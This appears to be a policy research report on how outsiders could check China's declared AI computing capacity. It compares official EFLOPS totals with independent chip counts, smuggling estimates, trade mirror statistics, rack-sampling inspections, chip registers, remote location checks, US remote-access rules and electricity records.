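Jiangsu, a rich coastal province north of Shanghai, had 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute in 284 data centres at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is 4.1% of the national total and above the provincial average of about 51 EFLOPS, which is plausible for a province that claims to be among the leaders.

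Shanxi reported 32 EFLOPS in June 2025, Shanghai reported 100 in July, and Qingyang, a data-centre cluster in Gansu, reported more than 50 around the middle of the year. With the earlier figures for Beijing and Shenzhen, these add up to 277 EFLOPS, or 35% of the national total for June. That share is not suspicious, but adding up these figures is a weak test. A stronger test would need all 31 provincial totals for the same date and in the same format, with a rule on whether to include unfinished sites.

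The figures for the government's eight national computing hubs are harder to reconcile. The hubs are regions Beijing chose for large data centres under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. In the first quarter of 2025 they had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing power, 80.8% of it for AI, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. That is about 174 EFLOPS of AI computing power, or 23% of the national AI total. A year later the hubs' share was over 80%, according to CGTN (2026), which means more than 1,500 EFLOPS.

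The hubs would therefore have gained at least 1,330 EFLOPS in a year when the whole country gained about 1,130. Both figures can be true only if the rest of China lost about 200 EFLOPS, a third of what it had. A loss on that scale is very unlikely while provinces were competing to build, even if a few old data centres closed. Either the agencies enlarged the hubs' boundaries or the two hub figures use different formats or methods. This is probably a second series break, which the press reports of the hub figures do not mention.

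Even a full set of provincial figures might not show whether MIIT's national total is accurate. If that total comes from provincial platforms, the provincial figures will add up to it whether or not they are correct, just as provincial GDP has nearly matched the national figure since the NBS took over both calculations.

### How much of the total is monitored

The NDA runs a national platform that monitors data centres and helps direct work to those with spare capacity. At the end of March 2026 it covered 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or 73%. By the end of July it covered 1.45 million of 2.45 million, or 59%, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026).

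| PFLOPS (FP16) | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 1.88 million | 2.45 million |
| On the NDA's platform | 1.37 million | 1.45 million |
| Not on the platform | 0.51 million | 1.00 million |

The unmonitored part almost doubled in four months, to about a million H100-equivalents. The platform added only 80,000 PFLOPS while the total grew by 570,000. New data centres may take a while to connect. Some of the 570,000 may also have been older compute that the NDA had just started to count, in which case the true March coverage was lower than 73%.

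MIIT has a separate system, the China Computing Power Platform, and said in September 2026 that all 31 provinces had connected to it, according to 每经网's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). He Baohong, the chief engineer of CAICT, said the platform made it possible to determine how much compute the country has. But a province can connect its platform to the ministry's without connecting every data centre there. MIIT's plan for 2026–2030 calls for more automated monitoring, so some of the data probably still come from people filling in forms.

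That distinction matters a great deal. Reported pollution jumped when China's air monitors began sending their readings straight to Beijing. A platform that reads the number of working chips from an operator's servers would provide useful evidence, but one that stores whatever capacity the operator types in would only deliver the same claim faster. The NDA and MIIT could make their totals more credible by publishing how much of the compute is read from servers and how much is entered by operators.

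If China declared 2.45 million PFLOPS, the NDA could give an inspector platform data for only 59% of it, even with good monitoring. It would have to rely on figures reported by firms and provinces for the other 41%.

### An outside count of chips

The best outside check is the ChinaTalk article, in which Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip China had obtained. Zakaria estimated legal imports mainly from sales estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and counted Chinese chips using company reports and Epoch's data. Zakaria estimated the number of smuggled chips with a simulation based on news reports and earlier estimates.

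| Chips inside China | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total | 1,816,000 | |

The official total for the end of 2025 comes to 1.61 million H100-equivalents, 11% below this count. An official figure should be somewhat lower than Zakaria's, because it is supposed to measure working capacity, whereas Zakaria counted chips that had been sold, including any that had burned out or were still in a warehouse. ChinaTalk also seems to have made its estimate without using the government's. After publication, a reader posted the NDA's figure in the comments and asked whether it changed anything.

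ChinaTalk converted chips using their 8-bit speeds, whereas the official total uses 16-bit speeds. This makes little difference for most of the imported chips. For example, the H20 and the H100 both run twice as fast at 8 bits, so an H20 counts as 15% of an H100 either way. But a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits would count for twice as much in the official figures as in ChinaTalk's. The calculation also assumes that chips reach the speeds their manufacturers claim, which ChinaTalk doubted for some Chinese chips.

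The agreement between the two totals is much less impressive once the ranges are included. The low ends of the three estimates add up to 1.15 million H100-equivalents and the high ends to 3.02 million. The true 90% range is narrower, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Still, China could have announced anything from about 1,140 to 2,980 EFLOPS without clearly contradicting the count.

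Errors in the official total could also cancel out. If no firm reported its smuggled chips, the official total should have been close to the 1.36 million legal and Chinese-made chips, but it was 18% higher. Exaggerated local figures could have offset the unreported chips, making the total look right even though many of the entries behind it were wrong.

The comparison shows that at the end of 2025 China was neither overstating its AI compute fivefold nor reporting only a small fraction of it. But ChinaTalk's estimate is too rough to reveal a hidden cluster of 101,000 H100-equivalents, which would be less than 6% of the estimate. The comparison also doesn't cover the roughly one million H100-equivalents added to the official total since December 2025.

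ChinaTalk's headline estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million. This includes about a million that Chinese companies rent or own abroad, which a total for facilities in China would exclude. Comparing 2.8 million with the official 1.6 million would therefore wrongly suggest that Beijing had left out over 40% of its compute.

### An estimate from the work the chips do

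In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how many chips China's AI services need. He also arrived at 2.8 million, and did not see Zakaria's result until both had finished.

The calculation starts with inference, which means running finished models for users. Corvino estimated that this uses about 237,000 H100-equivalents around the clock. Businesses that build AI models into their own software account for the largest part, about 50,000, which Corvino set at 40% of the American level. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for another 45,000, the figure Corvino trusted least. The 300 million people who casually chat with AI need only about 1,000.

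Inference chips are idle between requests. Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time, so the country needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 inference chips. For training, Corvino scaled up from DeepSeek's reported run to reach 298 million chip-hours a year. If each training chip provides 2,336 useful hours a year, that takes another 128,000 chips, for a total of about 558,000.

In the last step, which matters most, Corvino assumed that only 20% of the AI chips China has bought are operating at any moment, because the others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

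| Share of all chips operating | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

The 20% came from conversations and from ranges others had proposed, and Corvino was open about how much depended on it. The calculation can produce anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so it offers little support for the supply-side estimate, even though the central figures match.

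Corvino also appears to correct for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are waiting for requests and training chips that are between runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, Corvino should have divided only the number of working chips by 20%. That number is 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training, so the total would be 1.4 million. With shares of 30% and 10%, the total would be 0.9 million and 2.7 million. The official 1.61 million falls well within this corrected range, but the range is so wide that almost any other plausible figure would too.

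MIIT's utilisation rate cannot replace Corvino's guess. The ministry said 71.4% of rack capacity was in use in June 2026. That rate normally measures how many racks contain equipment, so a rack full of AI chips counts as used even if the chips are idle. It also covers ordinary servers.

### The "dark compute" headline

When MIIT announced 1,882 EFLOPS in April 2026, the South China Morning Post compared that figure with China's entries in the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Star reprinted the article as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a headline that suggests China had been hiding nearly all of its computing power.

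The two numbers measure different things. The Top500 uses a test that requires 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than FP16, and it records the speed a machine reaches rather than the speed on its specification sheet. According to the article, the figures are not directly comparable, and 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to an estimated 120 to 230 under the Top500's standard. That alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700.

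The rest is mostly a difference in coverage. The Top500 lists individual supercomputers whose owners choose to enter them, whereas MIIT's total covers AI data centres across the country. Chinese institutions have also stopped submitting their most advanced machines, according to Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders. So China probably has some powerful supercomputers that aren't on the list, but readers can't tell from the headline how many.

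The same comparison would make the United States look secretive too. Its fastest listed machine reaches about 1.8 EFLOPS, but by the article's estimates the country holds at least half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI put the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents, and half of that is nearly 10,000 EFLOPS in FP16.

Serious outside estimates, such as ChinaTalk's, are of the same order of magnitude as China's official total. An official who read only the headline might accuse China of concealment based on a number it had just announced.

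### Idle local centres

Chinese sources are fairly frank about how unevenly the country uses its AI data centres. CAICT's 2025 report says that workloads vary widely and that centres built by local governments or state-owned investment companies in particular need to become more useful. It describes a habit of prioritising construction over operation, and recommends that governments prevent a rush into low-quality duplicate projects.

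The report gives no figure for idle capacity, and its individual examples are mostly successes. A centre in Ningbo has used over 80% of its capacity since it opened in 2023, and one in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, filled more than 80% within three months. An institute that wanted to promote the industry would choose such cases, so they don't show how much capacity the average centre uses. The report's criticism is more credible, because CAICT works under the ministry responsible for the sector and gains nothing by embarrassing it.

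CAICT found that even a well-performing cluster reaches only 40–50% of its theoretical speed during training. The official EFLOPS totals use theoretical speeds, so they are an upper limit on the work the country could do.

Many local centres are also too small for the training runs that an agreement would be most likely to limit. CAICT says the largest models need clusters of at least 10,000 advanced chips, while many local centres have a few hundred PFLOPS. Wuhan's has 400 PFLOPS, equal to about 400 H100s. It would take about 250 such centres to match the 101,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example. Chinese telecoms companies have trained models across sites up to 300 kilometres apart, but only in trials, and linking hundreds of small centres with different chips would be far harder.

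China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, according to MIIT. A list of those sites would be more useful than the national total for an agreement about large training runs, and inspectors could visit all of them.

Idle compute should still appear in a declaration. An owner can put idle chips to work within days or move them to a larger site, so a cap that ignored them would be easy to evade. But idle chips make outside checks harder, because an analyst who estimates compute from the services people use, as Corvino did, will not see them. If half of a city's declared capacity is idle, the analyst cannot easily tell whether that half exists.

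### The 2030 target and the next change of format

MIIT's plan for 2026–2030 sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030. To reach it from the September 2026 total, China's compute would need to grow by about 37% a year, compared with 146% over the previous year. Forecasts have been too low before. In early 2025, IDC (2025) predicted that China would have 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official total for the end of 2025 was 53% above IDC's forecast, and by September 2026 the total had almost reached the forecast for 2028, though wider coverage may account for part of the difference.

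Another change of format could make the target much easier to meet. AI developers are moving from FP16 to FP8, which uses 8 bits for each number. The Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) reports that Chen Zhi of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads said FP8 doubles computing efficiency. DeepSeek has already adopted a version of FP8 designed for the next generation of Chinese chips.

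In FP16, 9,800 EFLOPS equals about 9.9 million H100-equivalents. If China switched to measuring in FP8, it could meet its target with about 5 million, and a foreign government that missed the change would think China had twice the compute it really did. Under a cap of 9,800 EFLOPS, a state could make the opposite switch, from FP8 to FP16, and double its chips without exceeding the cap. An agreement should therefore specify the number format and require each state to list how many chips of each model it has, so that anyone can recalculate the total.

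## Checking a declared chip inventory

If China declared its AI chips by model, number and location, an inspector could compare the total with the number of chips China has bought, smuggled and made, then check a random sample of the declared racks. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in, so the comparison could miss more than a million H100-equivalents. A few hundred random checks would show fairly reliably that the declared chips exist, but they would not reveal a data centre missing from the list.

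### The stock balance

The number of working chips in China should equal legal imports plus smuggled imports plus domestic output, minus retired chips. Subtracting the declared number from this total leaves a residual, as in the coal balance.

| Term | Who holds the evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Nvidia and other sellers, US licensing officials, Chinese customs | Good, because several parties keep separate records |
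| Domestic output | Chinese chip designers and factories | Moderate; outsiders see some of the inputs but not the output |
| Smuggled imports | Smugglers and buyers, and investigators in a few cases | Weak |
| Retirements | The chips' owners | Very weak unless inspectors see the dead chips |

Recent legal imports are particularly well documented. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must have the chips tested by a third party in the United States and must check who the customer is. Each licensed chip should therefore leave several records outside China.

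Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips account for about 4% of the million H100-equivalents that China's official total gained between December 2025 and September 2026. Nearly all the rest must have come from Chinese factories, smugglers, late installation of older chips or better counting. A balance for 2026 would therefore depend mostly on the quantities outsiders know least about.

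A government could easily hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. If it held 1.6 million H100-equivalents and falsely declared 6% of them retired, it would have 96,000 to use in secret, almost enough for the training run of 3 × 10^26 operations described earlier. Inspectors should accept a retirement only after they have seen the chip and recorded its serial number.

### How much the smuggling estimate could hide

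Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (90% interval), with a median of 660,000. The table shows these figures plus ChinaTalk's central estimates of legal imports and domestic output, minus China's official total for the end of 2025, with no allowance for retired chips.

| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Low smuggling | Median | High smuggling |
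|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,654,000 | 2,024,000 | 2,964,000 |
| Official total | 1,610,000 | 1,610,000 | 1,610,000 |
| Residual | 44,000 | 414,000 | 1,354,000 |

If smuggling is low, the official total is almost complete, and a few broken or uninstalled chips would explain the gap. If smuggling is high, the total omits 46% of the chips in the country, enough for thirteen clusters of 101,000 H100-equivalents each. An inspector with only these estimates could not tell which was true. Uncertainty about domestic output further widens the range of possible gaps.

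The differences in coverage and conversion described earlier could explain the median residual of 414,000, so it is not evidence of concealment either. But a government that wanted to hide 400,000 H100-equivalents could cite the same differences.

### How Epoch AI made the estimate

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow separately at each end.

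For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news reports. The cases totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them accounted for almost 90% of that. US prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 came from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres.

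Epoch AI reduced these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived. Epoch AI then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It put the detection rate at 10–80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A note to the same report gives the range as 10–60%.

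The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers and that most sold between 204 and 12,000 chips each. For example, if 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would have sold 120,000 in total. Some buyers deal with smugglers directly, so Epoch AI assumed that sellers handled about 82% of the trade, which would raise the total in this example to about 146,000. The median estimate for both years combined was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

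Much of the information about sellers is poor. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for single cards about 400. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers might have advertised the same chips, or a seller might have had none.

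Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated results, which made the final range narrower than either original range. This narrowing is justified when the two methods' errors are independent. The errors here probably are not, because several cases appear in both estimates, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Agreement with other estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk built its smuggling figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips is 23% above ChinaTalk's, but its median in H100-equivalents is 47% higher, because it assumed that smugglers had brought in more of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s. To work out the total computing power, an inspector would need to know which models were smuggled as well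 as how many chips.

The evidence has changed since April 2026. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the alleged total falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000, although Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing. However, Grunewald cites a report in *The Information* that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than the total in Epoch AI's list of cases, but nobody has established how much the two overlap.

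### Servers from Malaysia

Trade figures offer a way to check a declared chip inventory without catching smugglers. When goods move from Malaysia to China, both countries' customs offices record them, and economists call the two records mirror statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

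Smuggling could produce this difference because importers and exporters face different laws. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. An exporter in Malaysia has to hide them, particularly since Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in 2025. Malaysian officials intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that someone had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded it as components, while China might have recorded it as servers.

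The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's H100 cases, or 180,000 at the prices in the Supermicro case, where many of the chips were newer. That is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. Adding these chips to the known cases could count some twice, because some chips in the known cases may have travelled through Malaysia.

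Mirror statistics can disagree for innocent reasons. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporter may record only the next port, so servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in one set of figures and not the other. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may never enter the export figures. The category also includes servers without AI chips. Juniewicz therefore describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

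China reported the higher figure, and its customs office had no apparent reason to suppress it. That could change under a cap on compute, which would give importers, or Beijing itself, a reason to hide the chips. An agreement should therefore require both sides to keep publishing detailed trade figures, and inspectors should save those already published.

Records of individual shipments have captured much less. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in 2023–25. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Such records are better for identifying the companies involved than for estimating the total.

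### Chips made in China

Chips made in China don't cross a border, so they don't appear in mirror statistics, and Nvidia's sales records don't cover them either. They already make up about half of ChinaTalk's count, and its 90% range for them is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide. If domestic output eventually reached 4 million and the uncertainty stayed proportionally the same, the range would be about 2.4 million wide, and even perfect knowledge of imports would be of little use in checking a declared total.

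Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute, and suggests the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But 1% of Nvidia's worldwide output could still be a large part of the compute China adds in a year if imports stay low.

For now, outsiders can indirectly check a declared chip inventory against foreign suppliers' memory sales. An AI chip needs a known amount of fast memory, so the suppliers' sales records put an upper limit on the number of finished chips. The limit fails if memory is smuggled too, or once Chinese companies make enough of their own.

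Inspectors would need factory records to check a declared chip inventory. Each silicon wafer holds many chips, and some do not work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a year with 60 AI chips on each. If half the chips work, it produces 3 million. If it claims that only 40% work, it can declare 2.4 million and leave 600,000 undeclared. To detect this, inspectors would have to see the test results or count the rejects, but Chinese chipmakers treat the share that works as a commercial secret. The total from the factories should also match the number that data centres declare, after allowing for stocks and exports.

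### Sampling the declared racks

Once the totals look plausible, inspectors can check whether the declared chips exist. Suppose 1% of the declared racks are false, either empty or containing something other than the listed chips. If inspectors check 300 racks at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false rack.

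| Share of declared racks that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many racks the country has. If 1.6 million H100s sat in racks of 32, there would be 50,000 racks, and if 1% of those were falsely declared, 16,000 chips would be missing. A government that moved 101,000 chips to a secret site but kept declaring them at the old ones would have to falsify about 6.3% of its racks. With 46 random checks, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified rack.

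This works only if inspectors draw the racks at random from the whole national list. If they instead picked five of China's 52 largest sites, and all the false racks were at one of the 52, they would have less than a 10% chance of picking that site. Inspectors also need to recognise false racks. If they noticed only half of the false racks they checked, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

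These checks cannot find an undeclared site, because its racks are not on the list. They would still help by forcing a cheat to obtain extra chips instead of borrowing declared ones. Finding hidden sites requires other evidence, such as the stock balance or electricity use.

Inspectors should also arrive with little or no warning. The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop smuggling, would allow regulators to rely on "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objected that a company could move the evidence before a scheduled visit. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US House committee that smugglers had already exploited advance notice of an inspection by putting copied serial numbers on other servers.

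Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows how hard it is to interpret a count spread over many sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025. Nvidia looked for them late that year at the US government's request and found about 86,000. It said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia then visited more warehouses and said it had found nearly all the remaining chips, but did not publish a count for each site.

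Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the later count may be right. But Nvidia was looking for chips it had sold, and moving chips between visits could have made the total look complete. The US government was evidently not satisfied. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist in November 2026, and that the Justice Department has a criminal inquiry open. A treaty inspector would need to stop chips from moving between sites during a count, or record each chip's identity so that nobody could present it twice.

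### Registers and serial numbers

A chip register would list every chip's serial number, model, owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. Inspectors could then ask to see a specific chip instead of counting boxes. They would notice if the same number appeared in two places, or if a chip that Nvidia had shipped to Bangkok turned up in Shanghai.

A serial number on a label is easy to copy, but Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a secret digital key. An inspector can send such a chip a random message and check the signature it returns, which a different chip with a copied label could not produce. The chip has to be running during the check, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has extracted the key.

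For imported chips, inspectors could compare the register with the manufacturer's production records, which are outside Beijing's control. For chips made in China, both the register and the production records would come from Chinese companies. A foreign government would have to station inspectors at the factories or accept the manufacturers' word about how many serial numbers they had issued.

Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason to leave them off the register. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline would make the opening inventory more complete. US officials might reject an amnesty, since it would legalise hundreds of thousands of chips that export controls were meant to keep out of China.

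### Remote location checks

Timing a chip's replies can also help prove where it is without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds must have come from within 500 kilometres. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than a signal can travel the distance.

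Timing a chip's reply to a server locates the chip accurately enough for export controls. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is not in China. The method is much less useful for checking a declaration inside China, because a declared data centre and a secret one in the same city would give almost the same result.

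Location checks could nevertheless improve the smuggling estimate. If Nvidia's chips around the world had to reply to them regularly, the number that stopped replying would put an upper limit on how many had gone missing. Some of those chips would have broken or lost their connection, and a smuggler could keep a chip offline. But inspectors would have a list of specific chips to trace, which is far better than guessing the detection rate. The system would not cover chips smuggled in before it started.

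Tracking is not yet compulsory. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement, and Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes growing interest among US policymakers. The Chip Security Act would require some security mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law, but regulators could choose inspections or company statements instead of remote checks. In November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill.

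In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The basic method is simple enough that Foster's account is believable, but running it on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it would be much harder.

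In July 2025, after US lawmakers had called for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a back door. Beijing is unlikely to accept a location system that Washington controls, but the two countries could agree on an open design that both had examined, with servers in each country that both could inspect. They would then have to decide whether Chinese manufacturers must install it too.

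### Chips abroad

Even a perfect inventory of the chips inside China would leave out those that Chinese companies own or rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100-equivalents. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

A developer can also carry its data abroad by hand instead of sending it over the internet. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report. A training run like this would appear in neither China's chip inventory nor its electricity figures.

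Ownership is a poor guide to who uses chips within China too. Epoch AI notes in its data on chip owners that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, the developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an inventory organised by owner would list those servers under the drone distributor, a company with no obvious connection to AI.

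Suppose a Singaporean firm owns 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. Depending on the rule, Malaysia, Singapore or China might have to declare them. If each state can choose its own rule, all three might declare the chips, or none might.

The host state should declare the chips, because only it can admit inspectors to the building. But the user's state should separately report the large amounts of compute its companies own or rent abroad. Inspectors could then compare the two lists, as economists do with mirror trade statistics. If Malaysia listed 100,000 H100s rented to Chinese developers and China listed 60,000, inspectors would know where to ask about the other 40,000. This would work only if Malaysia and other host countries joined the agreement, and those that profit from renting to both sides might prefer not to.

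### The US rule on remote access

US law used to treat owning and renting advanced chips differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply these chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. Renting chips to those companies was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was Chinese.

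The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This rule applies wherever the data centre is, and also if it takes on such customers after buying the chips. A separate requirement covers exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though US-owned companies can avoid it by reporting the shipments.

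The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the number format used. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of the training run in the earlier example. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing a cluster between connected buildings.

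If companies comply, their licence applications will record who rents large amounts of compute abroad, in which data centres and for whom. Inspectors could compare those records with a Chinese declaration. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on shopping sites and social media, and their operators could later use the same chips to train a language model. A customer could also hide its Chinese parent behind a company registered elsewhere, and the rule doesn't cover Chinese-made chips that contain no US technology.

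China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the U.S. data-centre chip rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Countermeasures could make the records less complete, for example if Beijing told Chinese companies not to answer questions about who owns them. Data centres that already rented to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Washington would hold the applications, so other parties to an agreement could use them only if it shared them.

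## Checking declared electricity use

Chips are small enough to hide in a warehouse, but running them takes a lot of electricity. China's national electricity figures are far too coarse to reveal a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Records and measurements from a single site can show roughly how many chips could be running there, but not what they are computing.

### Three records of the same electricity

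Power stations meter the electricity they send out, grid companies meter what they carry and sell, and customers receive bills. These records should agree, apart from losses in the lines. Unrecorded stockpiles weakened the balance test for coal, but power lines don't store electricity, so the test works better for electricity.

Holz described a 2012 dispute over how easily these records could be faked. The *New York Times* had reported that local officials were forcing power-plant managers to hide the full extent of an economic slowdown from Beijing. A Western specialist in Chinese energy data thought this was hardly feasible at the five largest generating companies, which produced half of China's electricity. Smaller producers might manage it, but their figures would eventually have to match fuel, electricity and financial accounts. For example, managers who reported 10% less output than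 their plant produced would still have to explain the coal it burned and the money it received.

The argument has gaps. Holz did not name the specialist, and "eventually" could be too late to catch a training run. Comparing accounts is also better for detecting a false total than a false breakdown by user. If a grid company recorded a data centre's electricity as sales to an aluminium smelter, the generators' fuel, output and income would still agree. The state owns the largest generators and the main grid companies, so their records are a better safeguard against false reporting by a mayor than by the central government.

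### What China publishes

The National Energy Administration (NEA) said China's computing centres used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 1.6% of the national total. *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (廖, 2026) reported the figure in May. Xinhua reported that CAICT repeated the figure in August and said it was about 30% higher than in 2024.

The NEA's monthly statistics include a much lower figure, for a category called "internet data services". This category used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8% on a year earlier, according to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). The growth rates imply about 78 TWh for all of 2025, less than half of the 170 TWh. The category probably covers only firms whose main business is running data centres. Electricity used by banks, telecoms companies and government offices in their own data centres would then appear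 under other headings.

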